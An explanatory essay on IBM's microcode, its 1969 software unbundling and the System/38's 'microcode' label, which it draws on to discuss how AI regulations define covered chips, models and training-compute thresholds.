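# Hardware or software? IBM's 1969 unbundling, microcode, and the definition of covered compute and models in AI regulation

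## The layers of a computer and the terms used in AI rules

A computer is a stack of layers, with electronic circuits at the bottom and the programs that people use at the top. Most people use "hardware" to mean the physical machine and "software" to mean the programs that run on it. Engineers can often build the same function in either one, and they usually choose based on speed and cost. When a price or a legal duty depends on that choice, somebody has to decide where the machine ends and the program begins. IBM, then the largest computer maker, made that decision for itself in 1969, when it began to price some software separately. Legislators face a similar decision when they write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and must decide which chips and models the rules cover. In both cases, it matters who draws the line and how easily someone with a reason to move it can do so.

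### From circuits to applications

At the lowest level, a processor consists of transistors wired into logic gates, small circuits that combine signals representing 0 and 1. In his account of microprogramming (last updated October 2024), Mark Smotherman divides the processor into two parts. The data path holds numbers and does arithmetic on them. The control unit sends the signals that open and close the routes between the parts of the data path in the right order, so that a number reaches the adder and the sum goes to the correct location.

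Designers can build the control unit in two ways that produce the same signals. Smotherman's teaching example is a toy processor with four instructions, one of which is "add". An add takes eight time steps, four to fetch and identify the instruction and four to carry it out. In the seventh step, a control signal must switch the adder on. In hardwired control, the designer wires a gate that produces this signal whenever the current instruction is "add" and the step counter is at seven. Alternatively, the designer can fill a small memory, the control store, with rows of 0s and 1s, one row for each step and one column for each signal. The processor reads one row at each step, and a 1 in the adder's column switches the adder on.

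The rows in the control store are microcode. In the narrow sense, microcode is the set of low-level instructions inside a processor that carry out its machine instructions. IBM later used the word much more widely. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University published the idea in 1951, after noticing that the sequence of control signals inside a computer resembles the steps in a program.

The instruction set is the layer above the microcode. It defines the machine instructions that programs can use, such as "load", "add" and "branch", and the exact effect of each. People often treat it as the border between hardware and software, because a programmer can rely on it without knowing what lies underneath. The operating system is the program that shares memory, processor time and devices such as disks among the other programs. Applications, such as a payroll program or a chatbot, run on top of the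 operating system.

### One "add" on the System/360

IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in April 1964, is the classic case of very different machines sharing one instruction set. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964), the designers' own account, uses "architecture" to mean the machine as the programmer sees it, as distinct from the circuits and data routes that an engineer sees. A register (a slot for one number) that exists for the programmer may not exist as a separate part in the circuits.

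Take an instruction to add the number in one register to the number in another. In memory it is a string of 16 bits, half of them the code for "add" and half the numbers of the two registers. Shirriff (2022), in *Simulating the IBM 360/50 mainframe from its microcode*, traced what happens next on the Model 50, a machine from the middle of the range. The first microinstructions fetch the 16 bits, decode them and copy the two numbers into internal registers named R and L, which no programmer ever sees. Then comes a microinstruction of 90 bits, split into 28 fields that each control some part of the machine. It sends R and L through the adder and puts the sum back in R. In the same step it

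- stores the sum in the register that the program named,
- records whether the result was positive, negative or zero, and
- picks the next microinstruction according to whether the sum was too large to fit.

After that the microcode goes back to fetch the program's next instruction.

The other models carried out the same 16-bit instruction quite differently. The Model 30, the smallest, had an adder only 8 bits wide, so it needed four passes to add two 32-bit numbers. The Model 70, the largest of the six that IBM announced in 1964, did the addition with hardwired circuits instead of microcode. The table lists the design figures that Amdahl and his co-authors published beside the times in IBM's *System/360 Instruction Timing Information* (1964). The last column is the add time divided by the control-store cycle, which is the time needed to read one microinstruction.

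| Model | Data path (bits) | Control | Control-store cycle (microseconds) | One add (microseconds) | Cycles per add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | microcode | 1.0 | 29 | 29 |
| 40 | 8 | microcode | 0.625 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 50 | 32 | microcode | 0.5 | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| 60 | 64 | microcode | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 70 | 64 | circuits | none | 0.4 | n/a |

The largest machine was thus more than 70 times as fast at this instruction as the smallest, and a correct program gave the same answer on both. (IBM replaced the Models 60 and 70 with the similar 65 and 75 before delivery.) The designers set explicit limits on this promise of compatibility. A valid program that ran on one configuration would run on another if the second had at least the storage, devices and optional features the program needed, and if the program's logic did not implicitly depend on how long operations took. A program that broke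 the rules of the programming manual might give different results on different models. The models were compatible because they met a shared written specification, which IBM's engineers could implement however they liked.

The System/360 used microcode mostly to reduce cost, even though circuits were faster. It had a large instruction set, including single instructions that formatted a number for printing on a cheque. Shirriff explains that the cost of hardwired control rises roughly in line with the number of instructions, whereas a control store has a fixed cost and each extra instruction adds little. Microcode therefore made the most financial sense on the small machines. Smotherman gives monthly rents starting at about $4,000 for the Model 30 and about $35,000 for the Model 65.

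The control store also let one machine run programs written for another. Many customers had programs for the older IBM 1401, whose instruction set was different. IBM's first studies suggested that simulating the old machines with ordinary programs would make the work run two to ten times slower. Engineers on the Model 30 proposed a second control store that the operator could select with a switch to make the machine execute 1401 instructions. IBM then put parts of the simulators into microcode, which made them fast enough that many customers never converted their old programs.

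### Building one function in different layers

The encyclopedia entry *Hardware and Software* quotes a 1999 textbook by Andrew Tanenbaum: "Any operation performed by software can also be built directly into the hardware". Conversely, a program can simulate any instruction that circuits execute.

The System/360 instruction set included decimal arithmetic for business users, and different models carried out the same instructions with circuits, microcode or ordinary code. The Model 50 used microcode and, by IBM's timing formulas, took about 25 microseconds to add two nine-digit numbers. The hardwired Model 70 needed about 6, and the Model 75, which IBM sold in its place, had a separate adder for decimal digits. For the Model 91, a very fast machine for scientific work, IBM (1967) added a routine to the operating system that simulated the decimal instructions.

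IBM's *Data Processing Techniques* (1971), a booklet that explained microprogramming to customers, said that circuits are faster than subroutines and save memory, but are worth the extra expense only for functions that programs use often enough. Other functions can be handled by subroutines, which are pieces of ordinary code that a program calls whenever it needs, for example, a square root. The programmer may not know whether a function is carried out by circuits or a subroutine and, in IBM's view, did not need to know.

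A hardwired function is the hardest to change, because somebody must alter the circuits, and an ordinary program is the easiest, because its user can load a new version into memory. Microcode falls in between, and how easily it can be changed depends on how the manufacturer stores it. IBM etched the Model 50's microcode into copper, on sheets half a metre long. The Model 30's microcode was a pattern of holes in plastic cards the size of a punched card, which a service engineer could replace. The System/370 Model 145, a successor from the early 1970s, loaded its microcode each time an operator switched it on.

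The Model 145 stored its microcode and its customers' programs in the same physical memory. A special register held a boundary address, with programs and data stored below it and microcode from that address upward. In IBM's example, a machine with 288 kilobytes of memory would give 32 of them to microcode and 256 to programs and data. If the customer ordered more features for input and output, the split might become 34 and 254. Nobody could have told hardware from software on this machine by looking at what each was made of, because only the number in the register separated the two.

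Moving a function down into microcode also had drawbacks. IBM warned that a microprogram written for one model would not run on any other, that it was harder to debug than a normal program, and that a mistake in it could change the instruction set the operating system relied on.

Engineers call code in this middle region firmware. According to Smotherman, Ascher Opler coined the word in 1967 for the contents of a control store that users could reload. People soon applied it to microcode of any kind, and later to any program that a maker puts in a device's permanent memory, such as the code that starts up a personal computer. Today it broadly means code that is stored in a device, supplied with it, and makes it work. The word's meaning has changed a great deal in fifty years, although the things it names have not, and the meaning of a contract or statute that relies on such a word changes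 with it.

### Chips, models and training compute

AI rules use their own terms, but many of them describe the same kind of layers. An AI chip is a processor that can do a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Developers link thousands of these chips with fast connections to form a cluster, which works on one task as if it were a single large computer.

The cluster runs a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. During training, a program exposes the model to a great deal of data and adjusts the parameters little by little so that the model's outputs improve. The learned parameters, also called the model weights, determine what the model outputs together with the architecture. Anyone who copies the file that holds the weights has,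 for most purposes, copied the model.

Inference is using a trained model to produce an answer. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or add a skill. In distillation, a developer trains one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the other's ability without copying its weights. A model usually has other software around it, such as the interface customers use and links to other programs. Heim and Koessler call the weights and source code the "model" and everything beyond them the "system", but they add that people in the field have not agreed on the boundary between the two, a problem similar to the older one of separating hardware from software.

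Developers measure the size of a training run by counting arithmetic operations. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the run. It is easy to confuse this total with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can do per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

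For language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the total is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 8,000 A100 chips would need a little over four weeks for that at full speed, and in practice a good deal longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The rule is approximate. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those the calculation should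 include only the parameters in use.

### Why rules need definitions, and what a proxy is

To obey or enforce a rule, people must be able to tell what it applies to. If a law required safety tests for "dangerous models", each developer would have to judge whether its model was dangerous before running the tests meant to find that out. Lawmakers therefore write a definition. Anything that meets the definition is "covered", which means the rule's duties apply to it but not to things outside the definition, however similar.

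The property that lawmakers care about is often hard to measure, so they define coverage by a proxy, something else that goes along with it. For example, most countries use age as a proxy for maturity when they set a minimum voting age. People don't want officials to examine each citizen's maturity, and they accept that some 17-year-olds would vote more wisely than some 40-year-olds.

The best-known proxy in AI rules is training compute, and a model is covered if its training compute is above a threshold. Heim and Koessler justify this with a chain of correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails. Each correlation is loose, and they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They still prefer it as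 a first filter because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can help check it without seeing any trade secrets. Direct tests of capability come closer to the real concern, but they are harder to carry out and can't begin until there is a model to test.

A proxy can cover harmless things or miss harmful ones, and moving the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other. It can also invite avoidance, especially when people can escape it without giving up much. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly robust to avoidance because a developer who trains with less of it will generally get a less capable model, which poses less of the risk the rule addresses. This argument is weaker for improvements made after the main training run. By the estimates they cite, fine-tuning and other such improvements could raise a model's capability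 as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning itself typically used about 1% as much compute as the original run.

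## Which software IBM priced separately in 1969

Until 1969, a customer who rented an IBM computer paid one price for the machine and nearly everything needed to use it, including the operating system, a library of other programs, training courses and help from IBM's systems engineers, who often wrote programs for the customer. Burton Grad, a former IBM manager, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007) that IBM had carried this practice over from its punched-card machines, and that the other computer makers all did the same. Unbundling means pricing and selling separately what a company used to sell together at one price. IBM announced its unbundling on 23 June 1969, after almost four decades of disputes with the US government over how it did business.

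### From the 1956 decree to the announcement

Many of those disputes were about tying. A seller ties two products when it supplies one only to customers who also take the other. The antitrust concern is that a company that dominates the market for the first product can use the tie to take over the market for the second, even if rivals make a better or cheaper version. In 1932 the Justice Department sued IBM and Remington Rand for making customers buy punched cards from the firm that had supplied their machine, and in 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against IBM. Picker (2019), in *The Arc of Monopoly*, points out that the ruling did little to IBM's position, since IBM had 88% of the market for tabulating machines in 1932 and about 90% twenty years later. He also gives a more innocent explanation of such ties, which is that a company that makes its profit on the cards charges heavy users of the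 machine more than light users.

The government sued again in 1952. IBM settled in January 1956 by accepting a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as an order without deciding who was right. Langlois writes in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* that IBM had to offer its machines for sale on terms comparable to its leases, license its patents at reasonable rates, and help competitors into the punched-card business until IBM made less than half of all cards. Showalter and Edelson (2025) note in *Captured Innovation* that IBM also had to separate its service business, which processed customers' data for a fee. Grad later remembered the decree as having nothing to do with computers, but a *New York Times* headline cited by Picker reported that IBM had agreed to sell its electronic computers. None of the terms in these accounts required IBM to charge separately for programs.

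By the mid-1960s a few small firms were trying to sell programs as products. One of them, Applied Data Research (ADR), sold Autoflow, which drew flowcharts of a program's logic. IBM gave its customers a free program that did the same thing. *Intangible Machines*, a chapter on the legal history of software patents, quotes 1967 letters in which ADR's lawyer complained to IBM that it was setting the market value of his client's product at zero. IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, denied liability. The Justice Department had begun investigating IBM in January 1967.

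On 6 December 1968 IBM announced that it intended to change its software practices. That month its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr, set up a task force of more than a hundred people to work out how. Also in December, Control Data, which made very fast computers, sued IBM for monopolistic practices, alleging mainly that IBM had announced certain machines only to stop customers from buying Control Data's. On 17 January 1969, the last business day of the Johnson administration, the Justice Department filed its own suit, accusing IBM of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers, in part by charging a single price for hardware, software and services.

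Picker finds two possible theories behind that last charge. The first is that independent firms could hardly sell programs in competition with free ones. The second is that, because few independent firms could survive, any company that wanted to compete with IBM in hardware also had to provide software and services, which made it harder to enter the market. ADR filed its own suit in April 1969.

In June 1969, IBM announced that it would charge for 17 programs from 1 January 1970, and that it would charge separately for training and systems engineering. In return, it cut its hardware prices by 3%. Customers who already had the programs could keep them without charge.

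The size of the cut caused an outcry. Luanne Johnson, who had read about 150 press articles from the period, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Arch McGill* (1985) that many people had put the true cost of the software and services at 10–15%. One commentator complained that IBM was only taking back a 3% price rise from a few months before. Customers felt cheated because, by rough arithmetic, needing even one newly licensed program could leave them paying more than before. On a System/360 Model 30 renting for $4,000 a month, a 3% cut saved $120, while IBM (1970) listed one such program at $175 a month.

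### Why IBM unbundled

No court or statute ordered IBM to unbundle, so IBM was not evading a rule when it called some of its software "microcode", as a common story claims. It did not apply that label to the low-level software of its System/38 until nine years after it unbundled. The trial in the government's suit opened in 1975 and ran for six years, and on 8 January 1982 the Justice Department dropped the case as "without merit", with no settlement or remedy. Control Data had settled its suit in 1973 and ADR had settled for $2 million, so none of the three suits produced a ruling on whether IBM's bundle was legal.

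The threat of such a ruling was real, though. Watts Humphrey, who ran programming development at IBM, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* that the company's lawyers were very concerned about bundling. They had told managers that if a court judged IBM to be a monopoly, tying one product to another would be illegal regardless of its effects. Grad heard that the lawyers worried mainly about systems engineering rather than software. Customers paid the same price but received very different amounts of help, so those who got less could sue, as could competitors. Grad called this account anecdotal because he had not been present.

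Hugh Williams and Grad were two of the three people on the task force's software team. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Williams said that IBM unbundled mainly to avoid a Justice Department suit and would have put it off for another five years if it could. "There was no positive motivation," he said. He pointed out that IBM was already charging for its software through the price of the hardware.

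In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020), Tim Wu accepts this explanation and thinks Watson's autobiography settled the question. Watson decided to unbundle before the government filed its complaint, but Wu sees the decision as an attempt to head the complaint off, a common tactic in antitrust disputes. Showalter and Edelson also call the unbundling a direct response to the threat of enforcement.

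Langlois disagrees about how much the threat mattered, and thinks it hurried a change that was bound to happen. Hardware was getting cheaper while programming still took a lot of labour, and he cites the historian Steven Usselman's point that programming was using a growing share of budgets and staff. Other companies had also begun to sell equipment that plugged into IBM's machines and worked with IBM's software, and IBM could not charge for that use of its programs while their price was included in the price of the hardware. Langlois quotes a 2002 memoir in which Humphrey wrote that management wanted to unbundle "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit". One of IBM's own economic experts went further and denied that the government's suit had anything to do with the change. Picker concludes that the business and legal motives are hard to separate.

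Two facts favour the legal explanation, at least for the timing. First, Arch McGill, a manager in IBM's sales division, proposed selling software as a business in 1967 and again in mid-1968, and his superiors refused both times. They adopted the idea a few months after the second refusal, when the legal danger had grown but, by Grad's account, hardly anyone was yet making money from software products. Second, if IBM had mainly wanted to stop competitors' equipment from using its software for free, it should have started by charging for the operating system, which everyone needed. IBM kept the operating system free for most of the next decade. Langlois may still be right that IBM would have unbundled eventually. The participants gave their interviews 16 to 40 years after the events, and their accounts are better evidence of what they feared in 1968 than of what IBM would have done without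 that fear.

Watson did not get what he wanted, because the government sued before the task force finished. Grad thought the unbundling then helped the government's case, because it looked like an admission that bundling had been wrong.

### Software "essential to run the hardware"

Ted Climis led the three-member software team. Williams represented the product divisions, which designed the machines and wrote the operating systems. Grad represented the Data Processing Division, which sold the machines and had developed many programs with customers. They soon agreed to charge for applications. Their biggest argument was about operating systems.

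The product divisions did not want to charge for any of their system software. According to Grad, they argued that whether to put a function in hardware or in the operating system was an engineering trade-off. They had a point, since the Model 91 relied on its operating system for the decimal arithmetic that other System/360 models had built in. Pricing the operating system separately would have made Model 91 customers pay extra for a function that other customers got with the machine.

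The lawyers insisted that IBM had to do something about system software, Grad said in the Computer History Museum's *ADAPSO Reunion Workshop* (2002), a discussion among veterans of the software industry's trade association. IBM settled on a compromise that people there called "the line". Customers now had to pay separately for applications, programming languages and most utilities (programs for routine jobs such as sorting). The price of the hardware still included the operating systems, the routines that managed files, and the assembler, which translates machine instructions written in a form that people can read into the binary codes that the processor executes.

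IBM called the unpriced programs "system control programs", which Williams explained as software that IBM deemed essential to run the hardware. The assembler qualified because somebody needed a language in which to maintain the rest. Williams also reported two supporting arguments, that a free market in operating systems would be disastrous for hardware sales and that only a machine's maker would ever invest in writing an operating system for it. The first argument is about IBM's profits and has little to do with what a machine needs. Williams conceded that the personal computer had probably disproved the second, since Microsoft's operating system ran on other companies' machines.

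IBM licensed only the programs it charged for. Its staff debated whether they could license a program without pricing it and decided that they could not. According to Williams, IBM did not copyright the system control programs, so anyone could use them.

The words "essential to run the hardware" can mean several things. A computer can run a finished payroll program without an assembler, but its owner can't easily write a new one without some programming language. The table compares the narrowest reading of the test with what IBM did in the cases that Williams, Grad and others discussed.

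| Program | What it did | Could the machine run without it? | IBM's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | translated machine-level programs | yes, once the programs existed | free |
| RPG | language for business reports, used on small machines | yes | priced |
| Sort | put records in order | yes | priced, on most recollections |
| CICS | ran programs for many terminals at once | yes | priced |
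| TSO | added time-sharing to the main operating system | yes | free |
| TSS | complete time-sharing operating system | yes, with another operating system | priced, well before the main ones |

RPG (Report Program Generator) was the most borderline case. It was the standard language on small business machines such as IBM's System/3, and Grad said one could argue that it played the same role there as the assembler did on large machines. Williams replied, "One tried to argue that. And one didn't succeed." Yet practically everyone who bought a System/3 also got RPG II, the version for that machine, and Williams agreed that they more or less needed it. IBM evidently did not consider software "essential" just because a typical customer needed it to get any work done.

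In 1985 Williams thought IBM had priced sort programs and moved them to the Data Processing Division, but he told the interviewer to look up the announcement. Grad was sure they had not moved and doubted that IBM had priced them at first, though by 2002 he was listing sorts among the priced programs. If the test for pricing had been clear, two of the people who decided which programs to price could have used it to work out the answer, even sixteen years after the unbundling.

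CICS, the Customer Information Control System, was technically harder to classify. It let many people at terminals use the same program at once, for example to look up customers' accounts. To do this, it scheduled their work, divided up memory and stopped them from overwriting one another's files, as an operating system does. Lee Keet, who sold a competing product, called it a "sub-operating system" at the 2002 workshop. Martin Goetz of ADR said IBM could logically have treated it as part of the operating system.

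According to Grad, the boundary between system and application software was so fuzzy that the task force adopted a somewhat arbitrary rule, deciding whether to charge for a program based on which division had written it. The Data Processing Division had developed CICS with Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago electricity company, because the product divisions were not interested. It had developed IMS, a database system, with the aerospace company Rockwell for the same reason. IBM therefore charged for both programs. The rule had exceptions, however. ASP, a program that coordinated work between linked computers, was also classed as a Data Processing Division program, but IBM continued to give it away.

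IBM's pricing of time-sharing software, which lets many users work on one computer at once, was nearly the opposite of what the test implies. IBM included TSO in the hardware price, even though it was an optional addition to an operating system that worked well without it. TSS was an entire operating system, and its users could not have worked as they did without it, but IBM began to charge for it long before it charged for its main operating systems. Grad estimated that only seven to nine customers used TSS. Humphrey recalled that management had cancelled it because it was late and incompatible with the main System/360 software, although it did run at a few sites.

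### Tyres, petrol and the missing theory

During the task force's work, or perhaps afterwards, people at IBM defended not charging separately for the operating system by comparing a computer to a car. Grad remembered them arguing that IBM had to deliver a computer with an operating system, just as a manufacturer has to deliver a car with tyres. Williams said lawyers loved such analogies because they did not understand programming. A car also needs petrol, he argued, and drivers pay for that separately. If anything, he thought, the operating system was more like the petrol, which would have been a reason to charge for it.

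Tyres and petrol are equally necessary, yet the two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions, so necessity cannot settle the matter. The tyre comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a driver can replace the original set with another maker's, while customers in 1969 had hardly any independent operating systems to choose from. IBM made it less likely that anyone would write one by giving its own away. Petrol is a poor comparison because a driver uses it up, as Johnson pointed out in the 1985 interview. Grad noted that a customer could copy a free operating system from one machine and use it on the next five. This copying later became expensive for IBM.

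In 1985, Grad said of the line that "There was no underlying theoretic argument that would back up the position." The task force's members had not expected the line to last even three to five years, and thought a strong lawsuit would probably break it. Grad thought it survived because nobody sued.

At least one company, ADR, challenged part of the line IBM drew between free and separately priced software. Goetz said ADR was already tired of competing with free programs, and IBM's plan to include TSO with its operating system, on the free side of the line, finally drove it to court in April 1969. ADR also sold a rival to TSO called Roscoe, and Williams remembered working on a task force about a Roscoe suit, which he declined to discuss. ADR settled its 1969 suit about a year later without a judgment, and TSO stayed free. Nobody pressed a claim about the operating systems themselves far enough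 to make IBM defend its reading of "essential to run the hardware" before a judge.

### System software in the 1970s

For about five years after the unbundling, IBM hardly changed which software it priced separately. The Data Processing Division had to show that each new program would make a profit, while the product divisions went on giving away operating systems. By the late 1970s IBM was charging for all its operating systems, which it now supplied under licence.

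Goetz and Grad both said that IBM began charging for its operating systems mainly because free ones were helping its competitors. This reason had nothing to do with antitrust law or with which software was essential. Leasing firms bought IBM machines and rented them out for less, and in the 1970s other manufacturers began to build computers that could run IBM's software unchanged. Goetz said that these manufacturers were simply taking the free operating system. IBM had not priced the operating system separately in 1969 because it wanted to protect hardware sales, and it began to charge when free software no longer protected them.

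Competition developed very differently for the software IBM priced separately and the software it didn't. Independent companies did well with the kinds of programs IBM had priced, especially databases, where Cullinane, Software AG and Cincom competed with IBM's IMS. At the 2002 workshop, Grad put IMS's share in the 1970s at 20% at most, Keet bet that it was over half, and Goetz said it had fallen from a majority to about 40%. Other firms sold sort programs, utilities and accounting packages. IBM's own applications for large customers failed. The number of people developing software for the Data Processing Division fell from 400 to 500 just after the unbundling to about 100 by 1974.

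There was little competition for the software IBM kept free. A company in Reston, Virginia, tried to write a replacement for one of IBM's smaller operating systems, and ADR had Roscoe. Competitors did not appear even after IBM began charging for operating systems. In 1985, several years after the change, Williams said that nobody was really competing with IBM's mainframe operating systems and called them "marvelous moneymaking machines". Goetz thought that IBM was already too dominant by the time it began to charge. Williams pointed to how IBM sold its products. A customer bought the operating system, and usually CICS or IMS, in the same deal as the first machine. Competitors got their chance later, when the customer was looking for additions.

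CICS was the main exception among the priced programs. IBM's marketing staff had been willing to forecast only about 40 sales, but IBM eventually sold some 15,000 licences. Grad could think of no technical reason why competitors never made much headway against it. Keet attributed it partly to a change IBM announced in 1978, when he said his company's product, Task/Master, had more than 20% of the market. On IBM's smaller systems, the scheduler inside CICS would now control DL/1, IBM's database software. This design tied the two products together, although IBM had priced CICS separately nine years earlier. According to Keet, IBM's representatives agreed that it was a tie, told him that he could sue, and offered his company some contract programming work to make up for it. He neither sued nor took the work, partly because he was already thinking of adapting his other products to run under CICS.

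## Why IBM called the System/38's low-level software microcode

In October 1978, the same year it tied CICS to its own database software, IBM announced the System/38, a computer with a built-in database. IBM's laboratory in Rochester, Minnesota, developed it for companies that had outgrown the System/3 and its successors. On the System/360, microcode had carried out instructions such as "add". On the System/38, IBM used the same word for code that also ran the database, shared the processor among programs and moved data between disk and memory, and it treated all this code as part of the machine. Most of the evidence supports the designers' reasons for doing so over the popular explanation that IBM wanted to protect the code from its own unbundling policy.

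### From the processor to the operating system

In a volume of papers by the developers, IBM (1978) described the System/38 as a machine and three licensed programs: an operating system called the Control Program Facility (CPF), a new version of the RPG language, and a set of database utilities for people working at terminals. The machine consisted of the physical hardware and two layers of microcode, with an instruction set on top that IBM later called the Machine Interface.

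| Layer | Where it was | What it did | How IBM supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Program Facility | main memory | commands, messages, job control, file definitions | under its own licence |
| Machine Interface | a specification | defined the instructions that programs could use | with the machine |
| Vertical microcode | main memory | translated programs; managed storage, processes, devices and the database | with the machine |
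| Horizontal microcode | control store | carried out the processor's internal instructions | with the machine |
| Processor | 29 logic chips on one board | arithmetic and movement of data | with the machine |

Designers usually call microcode horizontal if each instruction is wide and controls many parts of the processor at once, like the 90-bit microinstructions of the System/360 Model 50. Vertical microcode has short instructions that each do one thing, so it looks much like an ordinary machine-language program. On the System/38, the horizontal microcode gave the processor an internal instruction set similar to that of an IBM mainframe. The vertical microcode was a large body of code written for that instruction set, which made it practically an ordinary program. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Glenn Henry* (2017), Henry, who managed the System/38's software, said his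 team had not needed any special notation for most of the vertical microcode: "It was PL/1, our system language". PL/1 is a high-level language, and IBM used a version of it for operating systems.

On most computers, programmers could have written directly for the internal instruction set. IBM did not let System/38 customers do this. It considered the boundaries inside the machine an internal matter and gave everyone outside IBM a different instruction set, one layer higher.

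*The IBM System/38* (Dahlby, Henry and colleagues, 1978) explained how far this instruction set was from the circuits. The System/360 had separate instructions for adding binary and decimal numbers, but the Machine Interface had only one numeric "add". A program listed the type, length and decimal places of each number in a dictionary, and the machine did whatever conversion and alignment the sum required. A file was an "object", and there were instructions for adding a record to it or deleting one, but none for reading the file's internal format byte by byte. Programs also could not tell whether an object was in memory or on disk.

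The processor could not execute Machine Interface instructions directly. After a compiler had turned a customer's program into these instructions, the vertical microcode checked them and translated them into internal instructions, which the processor then ran. Frank Soltis, the engineer best known for the design, recalled in MC Press Online's *Frank Soltis Father of AS400 Retires from IBM* that he had first built an experimental machine that interpreted RPG programs, working out what each statement meant every time it ran. He concluded from the experiment that it was better to translate a program once and then execute the result.

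The CPF ran on top of the Machine Interface, as customers' programs did. It provided a command language for operators and programmers, handled messages and organised jobs, but relied on the machine for much of what an operating system normally does.

### What the vertical microcode did

In its maintenance manual for the vertical microcode, IBM (1985) divided the code into 38 components. Their jobs included the following:

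- **Storage:** Programs and data stayed permanently on disk, and the vertical microcode copied them into main memory in pages of 512 bytes when a program needed them.
- **Processor time:** It started, suspended and ended processes (programs in the course of running) and managed their competing demands on the machine.
- **Devices:** Sixteen of the components dealt with input and output, including printers, tape drives, terminals and links to other computers.
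- **Security:** Every process ran under a user profile, which set limits on what it could do.
- **Database:** It stored, retrieved, updated and deleted records, and could give different programs different views of the same data. It also kept a journal of changes, and could group several changes so that they took effect together even if the system failed halfway through.

An engineer outside IBM would have called most of this an operating system with a database added. People at IBM came close to saying the same. Henry wrote in the 1978 volume that the instruction set provided many supervisory functions "previously found in operating systems". IBM wrote its maintenance manual for "program support representatives". On the website for his collection of old computers, Glenn's Computer Museum, Henry later listed microcode, the operating system and the compilers among the "system software" he had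 managed.

The name was still defensible. If the System/38's instruction set was the Machine Interface, the code that carried out its instructions was microcode even in the narrow sense, regardless of its size or the language IBM's programmers used. If the instruction set was instead the internal one, only the horizontal microcode was microcode, and the rest was a program. The physical machine does not determine which instruction set to count, so by choosing the Machine Interface, IBM also chose what counted as microcode.

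I think an outsider would have had the stronger case in this argument, because the vertical microcode translated a whole program of Machine Interface instructions before the program ran, as a compiler does. It also did much more than carry out programmers' instructions. IBM noted in the manual that some of its functions, such as storage management, were not directly visible to users.

### Whether unbundling explains the name

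The popular explanation is that an antitrust case in 1969 made IBM sell software separately, and that IBM called the System/38's low-level code microcode so that it would count as hardware. IBM could then treat the Machine Interface as the machine's native instruction set and change whatever lay below it. People who give this explanation cite Soltis's *Inside the AS/400* (second edition, 1997). Soltis was close to the design, but his book came out almost two decades after IBM announced the System/38, and an engineer's memory is better evidence of why IBM built the machine as it did than of how its lawyers and pricing staff classified the parts.

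The legal part of the explanation is wrong, because no court made IBM unbundle. IBM also did not need a new label under the 1969 policy, which kept system control programs in the hardware price. It could have classed the vertical microcode as one of those programs. By the late 1970s, though, IBM was charging for its operating systems, so the old exemption was disappearing. If the microcode label affected pricing at all, it was because of this later change.

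IBM's treatment of the CPF also counts against the idea that it was trying to keep system software out of separate pricing. IBM split what most people would call an operating system into two parts. The lower part came with the machine, but customers had to license the upper part, the CPF, as a separate program, just as they did RPG. The CPF probably had its own charge too, assuming IBM still followed its 1969 rule against licensing a program without pricing it, though IBM's technical papers give no figure. If IBM had wanted to avoid charging separately for its operating system by treating it as hardware, it would probably not have left out the part most visible to customers.

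The database is the best evidence that IBM had a commercial motive for calling this software microcode. Every System/38 came with database management at no extra charge, so IBM had in effect bundled again, on a new product line, a kind of software that it had unbundled nine years earlier. A company hoping to sell a database to System/38 owners would have had to compete with IBM's included version, as Applied Data Research had to with Autoflow. The classification therefore had commercial consequences, but this doesn't show that IBM adopted it for commercial reasons, and the developers' 1978 papers give technical reasons for putting the database in the microcode.

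### Changing the processor

The best-documented reason for the design is that IBM wanted to be able to change the hardware without making anyone rewrite programs. Henry wrote in the 1978 volume that IBM could alter both the hardware and the microcode "without affecting IBM or user programming". Dahlby and colleagues put independence from the details of the machine first in their list of objectives, and gave the size of memory addresses as an example of a detail that had tied customers to old designs. Henry gave the same reason in 2017, saying he had expected the hardware to change every year or two and saw no point in changing the software each time.

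Evidence of this kind is rarely better. Henry helped make the decision, gave the reason in print in the year of the announcement, and repeated it four decades later. He is also less likely to have invented the reason afterwards because his proposal had a known drawback. By his account, colleagues argued about the interface for seven years because it would make the machine slower, and it did slow down the first model.

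IBM later used the freedom it had gained. According to IT Jungle (2008), the interface changed enough to require a new translation of customers' programs only three times in thirty years: in 1988, when the AS/400 replaced the System/38; in 1995, when IBM moved the AS/400 to a different family of processors, PowerPC; and in 2008, with a new version of the operating system. Each time, the machine could automatically translate any program that still contained its original Machine Interface instructions. Owners of other programs had to get new copies from the supplier.

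IBM did not need the word "microcode" for any of this, however. It could change the lower layers because it stopped customers from writing programs that depended on them. It could have done the same if it had called the vertical microcode a "base operating system" and still kept customers out. The wish to change processors explains where IBM put the boundary, but only indirectly why it called the code below it microcode.

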